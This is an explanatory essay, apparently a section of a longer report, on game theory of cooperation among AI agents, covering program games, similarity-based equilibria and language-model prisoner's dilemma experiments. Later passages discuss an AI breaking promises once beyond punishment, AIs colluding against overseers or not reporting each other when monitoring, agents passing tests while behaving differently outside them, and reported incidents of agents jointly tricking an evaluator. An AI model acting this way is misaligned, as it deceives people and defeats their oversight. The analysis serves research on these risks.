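The most important assumption is that agents that don't deceive are completely transparent to each other. When Heller and Mohlin relaxed this, so that agents sometimes failed to see each other's goals even without deception, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was no longer stable, however much effort deception took. Making it harder to lie therefore isn't enough for the routing agent, which also needs a way to see an honest forecasting agent's goals.

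### When similar agents meet more often

In a survey of this literature, Alger and Weibull (2018) conclude that evolution favours material self-interest only if goals are private and the population is large and well mixed. A different kind of goal survives if agents with the same goals meet more often than they would by chance.

In their 2013 paper, Alger and Weibull describe an agent called homo moralis, which gives some weight to its own payoff and some to what would happen if its partner chose the same strategy. Let π(*x*, *y*) be the material payoff from using strategy *x* against strategy *y*. Homo moralis maximises

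(1 − κ)π(*x*, *y*) + κπ(*x*, *x*),

where κ is its degree of morality. At κ = 0 it is selfish. At κ = 1 it does what would be best if everyone did the same, even when it knows that its partner won't.

Evolution favours a κ equal to the index of assortativity, σ, which is the *r* of Hamilton's rule when one type is rare. A rare newcomer using *x* among agents that use *y* meets its own kind with probability σ, so it earns (1 − σ)π(*x*, *y*) + σπ(*x*, *x*) on average. Homo moralis with κ = σ maximises this same quantity. When the existing agents are of this type, they already use the strategy that would be best for a newcomer, so no newcomer can do better than they do.

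In the prisoner's dilemma, let *x* and *y* be the probabilities that the two agents cooperate. The standard payoffs then give

π(*x*, *y*) = 1 − *x* + 4*y* − *xy*.

When both agents maximise the homo moralis formula and use the same *x*, the solution is

*x* = (4κ − 1)/(1 + κ),

or 0 if this is negative and 1 if it is above 1. Agents always defect if κ is at most 1/4 and always cooperate if it is at least 2/3. In a 2012 draft, Alger and Weibull plot this case with 2 added to every payoff, which doesn't affect the answer. Siblings have a σ of 1/2. They would cooperate two thirds of the time and average about 2.56 points.

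None of this requires agents to see each other's goals. But σ is set outside the model, and Alger and Weibull point out that their agents can't choose partners or mimic each other. If selfish agents copied the moral ones' labels, σ would fall, and so would the favoured degree of morality.

### When agents choose their partners

In Wang and Wu's model, agents can leave one partner for another. Agents see public labels and know what mix of types each label contains, but they can't see an individual agent's goals. A situation is stable if partners follow self-enforcing agreements and no two agents could both gain by leaving their partners for each other. Wang and Wu then compare the material points each type earns.

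They find that "parochial efficient" agents always do at least as well as any competing type, even when goals are hidden. Such an agent cares about the pair's total points when its partner is of its own type, and gets no satisfaction from dealing with anyone else.

Suppose half the agents in a market are parochial and half are selfish, they all carry the same label, and everyone defects. A parochial agent has a 50% chance of being paired with its own type, and mutual defection gives such a pair 2 points in total, so the agent values its position at 1. It then proposes to another agent that they pair up and cooperate if both are parochial. If only parochial agents accept, the arrangement is worth 6 to it. If selfish agents also accept and then defect, the arrangement is still worth 3, because the agent expects a total of 6 half the time and doesn't care about the outcome when its partner is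 selfish. In both cases, it has a reason to leave its current position.

The same applies wherever parochial agents share a label with selfish ones, because selfish agents never keep an agreement to cooperate in a single round. So in a stable outcome, the parochial agents have separated from the selfish ones and cooperate among themselves.

Other goals that favour efficiency can fail when they are hidden. Wang and Wu also describe agents that put an efficient outcome first and their own payoff second. These agents do at least as well as any other when types are visible. When types are hidden, two of them may stay with bad partners because they fear that an outsider will join and respond badly, and in many games they do worse than other agents.

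Wang and Wu analyse the stable outcome but leave open how a market would reach it. They suggest that agents might sort themselves gradually if everyone could see who changed partners and how they behaved afterwards. This would require a good deal of public information about conduct in place of information about goals. Their model also assumes that there are no search costs and that agents know exactly what each label implies about its holders. On a real marketplace, a selfish agent could exploit several partners before its label reflected its behaviour.

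### The cost of complicated goals

An agent that works out the best response to each partner needs more computation than one that always makes the same move. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* (DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton) adds a penalty for this extra computation to models in which agents see each other's goals. The three work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies risks from advanced AI.

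Their main example is a game in which each agent chooses how much effort to make. An agent that chooses *a* while its partner chooses *b* earns

*a*(*eb* + 1 − *a*),

where *e* measures how much the partner's effort helps or hurts it. If *e* is 0.5, selfish agents each earn 0.444 points. Earlier work had found that evolution favours agents that add *e*/(2 − *e*) times their partner's payoff to their own, here one third. Two such agents earn 0.469 each, closer to the maximum of 0.5. If *e* is −0.5, evolution favours spite, with a weight of −0.2, and both agents earn slightly less than selfish ones would.

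When agents play only one game, even a tiny penalty for computation reverses these results, and the only stable strategy is a fixed one that always plays the equilibrium of the material game. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that penalties for complexity also prevent the secret handshake, because an agent that treats its own kind differently needs a more complicated rule than one that doesn't.

How much this protects defectors depends on how many newcomers arrive at once. If an agent loses 0.02 points by recognising its own kind in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a lone newcomer earns 0.98 among defectors that earn 1. Newcomers that make up a share *y* of the population average 1 + 2*y* − 0.02, so they do better than the defectors once they exceed 1% of the population.

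When agents play many different games, one general goal can be simpler than a separate rule for each game. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated ten agents that played two versions of the effort game. When the penalty for each extra rule was high enough, the agents settled on a single attitude toward others in both games, which could be altruistic or spiteful depending on the mix of games. When effort hurt the partner in 90% of games, the agents ended up with nearly the lowest total payoff.

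The researchers set the penalties just large enough to produce this result, at no less than a hundred times the cost of computing a best response. They acknowledge that this ratio may look unrealistic, but argue that learning a rule for every situation could in reality require far more resources than developing one general way of deciding.

DiGiovanni and colleagues also see a possible parallel in AI. Reinforcement learning adjusts an agent's behaviour according to rewards, somewhat as evolution changes a population according to fitness. Developers often penalise complex behaviour during training, and some researchers argue that neural networks favour simple functions anyway. Agents trained together on many tasks might therefore acquire a general concern for each other, or general spite. This prediction assumes that the agents know each other's goals. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that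 agents could learn these goals through repeated dealings, but acknowledge that agents often have reason to send false signals.

### Selection by developers and users

AI agents are copied in ways that partly resemble these models. A company that picks a trading agent by its results rewards earnings, whatever goals produced them. If the retailer and the freight company each count only their own points, each favours an agent that defects in one-shot deals with strangers. A developer that trains agents on their individual scores also pushes them towards defecting in such deals.

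But a developer can reward something else, such as the two sides' combined earnings. Whether agents with that goal spread depends on who chooses them. Suppose one developer's model runs 60% of all trading agents, the rest always defect, and no agent can recognise another's model. If the developer makes its model cooperate with everyone, its customers average 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points. If the model defects, they average 1. A developer that wants its customers to earn as much as possible therefore chooses cooperation. But the rival agents average 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 points, so customers who compare results will switch to them. Once the model's share falls below one third, its remaining customers would also do better if it defected.

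A marketplace could change the material payoffs by removing agents that cheat. If it catches a defection with probability *d* and the owner loses *L* points when its agent is removed, cheating a cooperator is unprofitable when *dL* is above 2. Pressure against cheating has to come from the marketplace or from victims, because an owner gains when its agent cheats a stranger.

In evolutionary models, a new type of agent usually starts with a few members, but a developer can update thousands of AI agents overnight. A new cooperative type could therefore reach 1% of the population, the share it needs to overcome the penalty for complexity, on its first day. A new method of deception could spread just as quickly. If the available AI models and tasks keep changing this fast, the population may never settle into the stable states that the theorems describe.

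Unlike natural selection, developers can test an agent before they copy it. But pooling limits what behavioural tests can reveal, because agents with different goals behave alike while they can be punished. When developers copy an agent that passes, they also copy whatever it would do once punishment is impossible.

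## Reading the other agent's decision procedure

An agent's past conduct shows what it did in the situations it faced. Its decision procedure determines what it would do in any situation, including a last round or a week when nobody checks. Agents that can read each other's procedures can therefore cooperate even if they meet only once and know nothing about each other's goals.

Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds that each have $10,000 left to spend. Both value work against global warming at 2 units per dollar, but each values cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both clean their streets, each fund gets 30,000 units, and if both pay for climate work, each gets 40,000. A fund that cleans its streets while the other pays for climate work gets 50,000 and leaves the other with 20,000, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. If donors insist that the funds use open-source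 AI to allocate the money, each AI can read the other's code before it decides.

Game theorists model this as a program game. Each owner submits a program instead of a move. Each program receives the other's source code and outputs its owner's move.

### Programs that cooperate only with copies

In the 1980s, Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described a program that cooperates if its partner's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot. If both owners submit CliqueBot, each gets 3 points. If one submits anything else, the other's CliqueBot defects and the owner who switched gets at most 1. Submitting CliqueBot is therefore an equilibrium even in a one-round game, where retaliation is impossible.

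This cooperation is fragile because renaming a single variable can end it. The routing agent and the forecasting agent do different jobs, so their code could hardly be identical. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. An owner could add a list of approved partners, but someone would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it.

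A program could instead run its partner's code to see what the partner would do. But if the partner also starts by running the first program's code, neither ever finishes. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a simple program that avoids this. It cooperates outright with a probability of 1%, and otherwise runs its partner's code and copies the result. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after about 100 levels on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and every program above it copies that move. Under the standard payoffs, an agent that always defects averages 1.04 points against this program, while one that always cooperates gets 3. The method is practical only if the partner's program takes little computing time to run.

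### FairBot and Löb's theorem

FairBot, which Barasz and colleagues analysed, cooperates if it finds a proof that its partner will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proof must use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. As long as these axioms prove only true statements, nobody can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only when its partner will cooperate too.

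Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, as Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove. This result is less obvious because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which looks like an endless regress, and mutual defection seems as consistent as mutual cooperation.

The proof uses a theorem that the logician M. H. Löb published in 1955. It concerns statements for which the axioms can establish that "if this statement is provable, then it is true". That sounds like a harmless thing to say about any statement, but Löb showed that axioms such as Peano's can establish it only for statements that they can also prove outright. For two FairBots, the argument runs as follows:

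1. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate", and suppose that it has a proof.
2. The first FairBot can then prove that the second cooperates, and the second can prove that the first does.
3. Each therefore cooperates, which makes the statement true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 follow from the two programs' code, so Peano arithmetic can establish that if the statement is provable, it is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove the statement itself. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

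The argument works even if the two programs share no code. They can be written in different programming languages and even use somewhat different axioms. A real program would have to stop searching at some maximum proof length, but the result still holds if that maximum is high enough.

The outcome depends heavily on what a program does when it finds no proof. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) studied CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its partner will defect. Its code is that of a length-limited FairBot with cooperation and defection swapped, and its results are swapped too. Two CupodBots find a proof that both will defect, so both defect and get 1 point each. Duclaux and colleagues also settled what happens when CupodBot meets the length-limited FairBot, a question that earlier researchers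 had left open. CupodBot cooperates and FairBot defects, so CupodBot gets 0 points.

### PrudentBot and the always-cooperator

FairBot also cooperates with an always-cooperator, which earns it 3 points when defecting would earn 5. PrudentBot, another program from Barasz and colleagues, avoids this by cooperating only if it can prove that its partner will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects.

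In its second search, PrudentBot tries to prove that FairBot would defect on an always-defector. This requires showing that FairBot will never find a proof that the always-defector cooperates. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that one. Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot assumes it as an extra axiom in this search.

These are the points that each program in the left-hand column earns in a single round:

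| | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Always-cooperate | Always-defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **PrudentBot** | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| **Always-cooperate** | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Always-defect** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

An agent that sees only its partner's conduct has to defect to find out whether the partner retaliates. PrudentBot can find this out by reading the partner's code, without defecting first. Barasz and colleagues proved that a program needs some check of this kind to cooperate with FairBot and also defect on an always-cooperator, because proofs about how its partner will treat it are not enough.

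In a population of FairBots, always-cooperators earn 3 points, the same as everyone else, so they can spread by chance and then let defectors in, as they do among tit-for-tat players. They can't spread this way among PrudentBots, where always-cooperators earn nothing.

Barasz and colleagues defend this treatment of always-cooperators with the example of a person who has a cold and would rather stay at home than infect anyone. The virus could mutate, put its host in hospital and perhaps start a large outbreak there, but it doesn't. Formally, the two are in a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody would infect their friends to repay it. The example is persuasive because few people care about the welfare of viruses. An owner who values its partner's points at more than two thirds of its own would do better with FairBot, which gets 3 points for each side.

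No program does best against every possible partner. Barasz and colleagues mention TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that would provably cooperate with an always-defector. It therefore defects against FairBot and PrudentBot, which protect themselves by defecting against always-defectors. Two always-defectors are also in equilibrium, no matter how well each can read the other's code. When Barasz and colleagues asked whether their results mean that intelligent agents will cooperate in one-round dilemmas, they answered "no, not yet". The proofs may take impossibly long to find, and the model assumes that the programs exchange their code with perfect reliability.

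### Cooperation between agents that think alike

Agents may know that they reason alike even if they can't read each other's code. Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two players who know each other to be rational should be able to cooperate in a single round. Hofstadter developed the idea in the 1980s and called it superrationality. Two rational players with the same payoffs should reach the same decision, just as two good students who work out the same sum get the same answer. That leaves only mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and both players prefer mutual cooperation.

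Superrational cooperation depends on the players reasoning alike. As Hofstadter pointed out, each must be rational, count on the others to be rational, count on them to count on this too, and so on. A player that accepts the ordinary dominance argument is rational in the usual game-theoretic sense, but it will defect against a superrational partner and get 5 points.

A player who is sure that its partner thinks the same way may still object that its own choice doesn't cause its partner's. Under causal decision theory, only a choice's effects count, so the player should defect. Under evidential decision theory, what the choice indicates about the partner also counts. If the partner makes the same move with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 3*p* on this view and defecting *p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 − 4*p*. Cooperating is better when *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%. Philosophers have argued over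 the two theories for more than fifty years. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that few people ever meet a copy of themselves, but software is commonly copied.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models reason this way in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, they told nine models how similar their partner was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%. The models mostly explained their choices by their own payoff and rarely by concern for their partner.

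Kundu and colleagues also define an equilibrium for such agents. Each agent assumes that if it changed its strategy, its partner would make the same change with probability *b* and would otherwise keep its current strategy. With two players, each agent then maximises the same formula as Alger and Weibull's homo moralis, with *b* in place of κ, so a selfish agent that expects its partner to mirror it behaves like a moral agent that doesn't. Under the standard payoffs, both players always cooperate once *b* reaches 2/3.

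A deceiver could take advantage of agents that trust similarity scores. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise, and three models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. An agent that cooperates when the score is high would also get nothing from a partner like GPT 5.4 mini, which defects no matter how similar the two are said to be. The relevant similarity is whether two agents make this particular decision alike, which a general measure may miss.

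### One number in place of the code

A reliable measure of similarity can support an equilibrium in which neither agent needs a theory about copies. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), each owner submits a policy whose only input is a number, the difference between the two policies plus random noise. The simplest policies cooperate if that number is at or below a threshold, and the difference between two such policies is the gap between their thresholds.

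In their example, a player gives up 1 point by cooperating and its partner gains 3. The noise is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If both thresholds are 1, the measured difference never exceeds either threshold, so both players always cooperate. If one player lowers its threshold to 0.9, the measured difference rises by 0.1 while its own threshold falls by 0.1, so it cooperates 20% less often and saves 0.2 points. But its partner cooperates 10% less often, which loses the player 0.3 points. The player loses more than it gains by changing its threshold, so the pair is in equilibrium.

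Under the standard payoffs, a player that made the same change, lowering its threshold to 0.9, would average 3.08 points instead of 3, because defecting on a cooperator earns more. With this much noise, the best shared threshold the two could sustain is 2/3, at which each cooperates two thirds of the time and averages about 2.56 points.

Like the folk theorem for repeated games, a theorem by Oesterheld and colleagues allows unfair outcomes if the measure of difference between policies is peculiar enough. With a more natural measure, and in games like their example where each player's move adds a fixed amount to both payoffs, the best equilibrium is unique and gives both players the same payoff, because two policies that treat each other very differently can't also be similar.

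Learning to cooperate in this way is difficult. Oesterheld and colleagues had pairs of neural networks play a more complex prisoner's dilemma and take turns adapting to each other. In 26 runs without prior training, the networks generally ended in mutual defection. A policy of cooperating with similar partners helps a network only if its partner already has one, so neither network gained by learning one first. The researchers then trained each network beforehand to do well against copies of itself and against random policies. After this training, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation, and payoffs averaged a little more than halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation. The networks cooperated almost fully at first but soon began to cooperate less.

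Duclaux and colleagues show that partial information doesn't help if each owner can replace its program with another that looks the same to the partner but makes any move the owner likes. In that case, if owners don't randomise over programs, every equilibrium of the program game has the same outcome as an equilibrium of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. Tests have this weakness if an agent can tell them from real dealings, because it can then behave differently outside the test without affecting the result. A shared model family, a signed card or a high similarity score can support cooperation only if an agent can't keep it while changing its move.

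### Revealing private information on conditions

An agent may want to disclose information to its partner but fear how the partner will use it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with two countries that dispute territory. The first doesn't know whether the second's army is strong or weak. The second could admit inspectors, but they would also find a weak point in its defences, which the first could attack.

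Suppose the second country would win a war with probability 0.8 if strong and 0.3 if weak, and that fighting takes 0.1 of the territory's value from each side. The second country will accept no less than 0.7 of the territory if strong and 0.2 if weak. If the first country thinks its rival has only a 20% chance of being strong, it does best by offering 0.2. A strong rival refuses, and the war leaves the first country with 0.1 on average and the second with 0.7. If the first country had known its rival was strong, the two could have split the territory 0.2 to 0.8, and each would have been 0.1 better off.

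DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is a program that reveals private information only if the other side's program also commits to the agreed split and to leaving the weak point alone. The two programs then exchange their information and carry out the deal. Otherwise, the program withholds its information and punishes the other side. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that such programs can reach any feasible outcome that leaves each side at least as well off as it would be under punishment, including every such outcome without waste.

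This would suit agents that hide their workings to protect business data. The retailer's agent could show its sales records only to a routing program that provably won't pass them on. However, the theorem assumes that disclosure is verifiable, so an agent can withhold information but can't falsify it. The approach removes the fear of disclosing true information, but it doesn't prevent an agent from faking evidence. DiGiovanni and Clifton add that current systems don't have these abilities.

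### Why a promise needs a reader

The argument about AI promises on If Anyone Builds It depends on this kind of inspection. The AI offers people a share of what it will gain if they let it grow into a superintelligence. The argument has five premises:

1. Once the AI is superintelligent, people can no longer punish it for breaking its word.
2. It will probably not value promises for their own sake. Human honour is a shortcut that evolution found in small groups that dealt with each other repeatedly, and AI training is unlikely to find the same one.
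3. It would then keep its word only if people's decision to release it had depended on whether it would.
4. For that, people must be able to tell an AI that will keep its promise from one that will break it.
5. People can't read an AI's mind well enough to do this, let alone foresee how it will decide after it has become far more capable.

If the premises are right, the AI loses nothing by breaking the promise, because people would have released it either way. The page applies this even to a case where a laboratory and its AI badly need a deal, because both know that a reckless rival is two months away from building a superintelligence that would destroy them. Even if the AI could bind itself to a promise, the laboratory couldn't tell whether it had done so or was lying or mistaken about itself. The laboratory would have the same doubt about any tools the AI offered for checking its mind.

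The page compares this to buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one nothing. A salesman asks $8,000 and says the car works. A buyer who can't judge cars should accept only if at least 80% of such cars work, but salesmen who notice that he can't judge them will offer him broken ones. Suppose a working car costs the salesman $5,000 and a broken one nothing. He makes $3,000 on an honest sale and $8,000 on a dishonest one. If the buyer brings a mechanic who recognises a broken car with probability *m*, the salesman makes 8,000(1 − *m*) on average by being dishonest, so he makes at least as much by being honest once *m* is at least 5/8. The mechanic protects the buyer from bad salesmen and gives ordinary salesmen a reason to be honest.

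The same calculation shows how well people would have to read an AI. Suppose it promises them a share *s* of its gains, and people release an AI that will keep its promise with probability *h* and one that will break it with probability *b*. Keeping the promise is the better policy if

*h*(1 − *s*) ≥ *b*.

If people can't tell an AI that keeps its promises from one that breaks them, *h* equals *b* and no promise of a positive share is worth keeping. People would have to be twice as likely to release a keeper as a breaker to make an AI keep a promise of half its gains. For a promise of 1%, they would need only a slight ability to tell the two apart. But a capable deceiver would try to remove even a slight difference, and it would only have to fool these particular readers. The page suggests that an AI might deal honestly with minds that can see through it and cheat everyone else.

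The calculation also assumes that the AI settles its policy before its release and sticks to it. FairBot does this automatically because its code is fixed. An AI that reconsiders afterwards and looks only at what its choice will cause will see that it is already free and that keeping its side of the bargain would only reduce its gains. Readers would therefore have to check how the AI will revise its plans as well as what it plans now. Anyone who understood an AI that well could probably build one that wanted to help in the first place, and would have little need for the bargain.

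### Cooperation without inspection

People who can retaliate don't need to know each other's intentions. The used-car buyer wouldn't need the mechanic if he kept coming back to buy cars. If the salesman cheats, he gains $5,000 now and loses $3,000 on each later sale, so honesty pays when the chance of another sale after each one is at least 5/8. The argument therefore depends heavily on Premise 1, and it applies to an AI that has escaped retaliation but not to one that still depends on its partners. According to the page, weaker AIs may still keep their deals.

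Premise 2 is a forecast about training, and game theory can't settle it. An AI that cared about people would keep its promise without any threat, but people would still have to know that it cared.

If inspection works for superintelligent AIs but not for people, it could help AIs cooperate at people's expense. Two such AIs could verify each other's intentions, or build a third AI they both trust and gradually hand it power. Duclaux and colleagues therefore treat cooperation between AIs as a possible danger. Developers often have one AI check another's work, and in that game mutual cooperation can mean neither reports the other.

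AIs might also ally without reading each other's code, because they can talk and bargain with each other far more often than with people. People who try to play AIs against each other may then face the same problem as a small nation that tries this with two great powers. Even if the powers are bitter rivals, their diplomats meet daily, so each soon learns what the small nation has offered the other, and they can settle matters without it.

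Frequent contact helps because agents can retaliate sooner; talk alone doesn't bind them to cooperate. Suppose every arrangement has a 20% chance of ending each week. For partners that deal once a week, the chance of dealing again (δ) is 0.8, and grim trigger deters cheating only if they notice at least 25% of defections. For two AIs that deal every hour, δ is about 0.9987, and they need to notice only 0.13%. The AIs can therefore sustain cooperation with each other on evidence too weak to sustain it with people who deal with them once a week.

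This doesn't guarantee an alliance. Colonial powers also fought each other over territory, and some local peoples gained by choosing the right ally. Developers could also erase an AI's memory between tasks, which would leave it unable to retaliate. But there are already signs that AI agents can work together against the people who test them. Duclaux and colleagues cite incidents involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, reported in 2026, in which agents collaborated to trick an evaluator. Some agents ended their own runs to get information for others.

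### What agents can inspect today

Today's agents can read short programs fairly well. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. Programs that make random choices were harder to predict.

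If the routing agent's mistakes are random, 88% accuracy is enough to make cooperating the better choice for the forecasting agent. Suppose the routing agent cooperates whenever it predicts that the forecasting agent's program will cooperate, and its predictions are right with probability *a*. A program that cooperates then averages 3*a* points and one that defects averages 5 − 4*a*, so cooperating is better if *a* is above 5/7. At 88%, cooperating averages 2.64 points and defecting averages 1.48. But an owner who can test many programs in advance will submit a defecting program that the routing agent mistakes for a cooperating one, and average accuracy then offers no protection.

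Language models are far harder to read than these programs. No known method can reliably predict from a model's billions of weights what it will do in a new situation. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a neural network reading its partner would have to take in a network at least as large as itself, while most networks are much larger than their inputs. They knew of no project that had successfully trained networks to do this. A model's written reasoning gives a partial view, but *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

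The weights are also only part of the decision procedure. Kundu and colleagues note that two agents are exact copies only if they share the same base model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions. The retailer could publish its model but keep the instructions secret, and one sentence in them could make an otherwise cooperative agent defect.

An agent may show one program and run another. Suppose the retailer shows the routing agent a FairBot but runs an always-defector. The retailer gets 5 points if the switch succeeds and 1 if the routing agent discovers it in time and defects. It would get 3 by running the FairBot, so switching has a higher expected score unless the routing agent discovers at least half of all switches. A third party that both owners trust could receive the two programs and run them itself, but then the agents rely on that third party's honesty as well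 as on the code.

The owners could still have their language models write and exchange short programs for a particular deal. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner argue that people can inspect and test submitted code, and sometimes formally verify it, in a way they can't with a neural network. Exchanging programs works best when the program's output is the whole move, such as a payment. But to cooperate, the forecasting agent has to produce a good forecast, probably with a large model that nobody can read. The routing agent could have proof that the program will choose to cooperate and still not know whether the forecast will be good.

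## How language-model agents have played

Researchers can put a language model in a game and record its moves, though nobody can yet read its weights well enough to predict them. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* to recover whole strategies. They described the repeated prisoner's dilemma without naming it, called the two moves L and R, and used the standard payoffs. They then asked five models for a move in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of a round, repeating each question 50 times.

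All five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation, and four of them always cooperated in the first round. They differed mainly in how they responded to defection:

| Model | Closest strategy | Mixed responses (times it cooperated out of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Forgiver | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Win-stay, lose-shift | 41 in the first round, 21 after mutual defection, 1 after exploiting its partner |
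| GPT-4o | Grim trigger | None |
| GPT-5 | Between win-stay, lose-shift and Forgiver | 27 after exploiting its partner |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Generous tit-for-tat | 13 after being exploited, 28 after mutual defection, 49 after exploiting its partner |

Forgiver defects only if its partner has just exploited it. Against an always-defector it therefore alternates between cooperation and defection, so the defector alternately gets 5 points and 1 point. This averages 3 points a round, the same as mutual cooperation. The defector gains nothing in an endless game, but if the game may end, it earns slightly more because the 5 comes first. Pal and colleagues found that all five strategies were in equilibrium with themselves in an endless game. When each round had a 1% chance of being the last, only GPT-4o's and Llama's strategies still were.

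When the researchers raised the chance of stopping to as much as 50%, GPT-5 and Gemini became less cooperative, as theory predicts. Claude Sonnet 4 kept playing Forgiver, even though at 50% a player who always defects against Forgiver expects 7.3 points and one who cooperates expects only 6. Llama switched to grim trigger whenever the prompt gave a chance of stopping. Grim trigger deters defection as long as δ, the chance of another round, is at least 1/2, so it was an equilibrium at every value tested.

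### Play in a known last round

Pal and colleagues also had the models play each other in ten-round games. When told that the game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated throughout. When told that it would last exactly ten, GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game, while the other four models still cooperated to the end. Cooperating in round 10 is odd for a player that wants points, because defecting then earns more whatever the other player does, and seeing this requires no backward induction.

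Some later models do defect at the end. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, ten of which measured cooperation. In the cooperation games that lasted ten rounds, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than 54% of the time through round 9. It never cooperated in round 10, and nothing in the first nine rounds would have warned a partner. This resembles the selfish player in the theory of Kreps and colleagues, which imitates tit-for-tat until the end is near.

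Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost 100% of the time at the start and still did so 57% of the time in round 10, compared with 10% to 20% for people in similar games. Affonso suggests that it may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that the model may instead not be applying backward induction.

Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation may also have fallen to 57% even though the model treated the last round like any other. It cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner had defected. Its opponents were fixed programs, some of which always defected. If 59% of them cooperated in round 9, those two rates alone would produce 57% cooperation in round 10.

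### Differences between companies' models

Across Affonso's cooperation games, the models' cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nine of the most capable models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only against fixed programs, once per combination of game and program, while the other sixteen, including GPT-5 Nano, also played each other. This difference in opponents can't explain much of the gap, because GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1% of the time even after its partner had cooperated.

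A developer's next model may play very differently from its last. Cooperation fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 6% in GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8% to 57% over several versions of Google's Flash models. A retailer that updates its forecasting agent could unintentionally turn it from a cooperator into a defector, while the name on the agent's card stayed the same.

The developer matters in Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, too. They ran seven evolutionary tournaments with the standard payoffs. Most began with 24 players, two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. After each of the first four phases, strategies that scored above average gained copies and the others lost them. The prompt told the models to maximise their total score and gave the chance that each round would be the last. These are the cooperation rates of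 the newer models in four of the tournaments:

| Chance that a round is the last | δ | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o Mini | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 85% | 88% | – |
| 10%, mostly language models | 0.9 | 93% | 96% | 96% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% | – |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% | – |

At a δ of 0.25, defecting throughout earns more than cooperating throughout, even against a perfect reciprocator such as tit-for-tat (an expected 5.33 points compared with 4). Gemini adjusted to this, but GPT-4o Mini didn't and had no places left by the third phase. By the fifth, Gemini held 16 of the 24 places, and a version of tit-for-tat that defects first held the other 8.

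Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and their rule for copying exaggerates small differences in score, so the final populations are weaker evidence than the cooperation rates. Still, one result is relevant to hidden decision procedures. In the 10% tournament with the newer models, the biggest winner grew from two copies to seven. It was a hand-written program that guesses which of four simple strategies its partner is using and plays the best reply.

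Treating any of these rates as a fixed trait of a model is risky. Llama 3.3 70B always cooperated after mutual cooperation in Pal and colleagues' experiment. In Affonso's games, it cooperated 14% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 22% of the time after its partner had defected, which rewards defection. Affonso's prompts announced the number of rounds and showed the full history, and Affonso's figures also include games other than the prisoner's dilemma. Either the prompts or the inclusion of other games could explain the difference, but a trading partner could not know which pattern to expect.

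### Strategies that models write to order

Owners could also ask a model to write a strategy and then run it as a program. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6) to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, 25 of each kind for each of three prompt styles. A model from the same company turned each strategy into code, and the programs played matches of 1,000 rounds. Zúñiga Bolívar then simulated populations of twelve agents in which attitudes that scored better spread until one had taken over.

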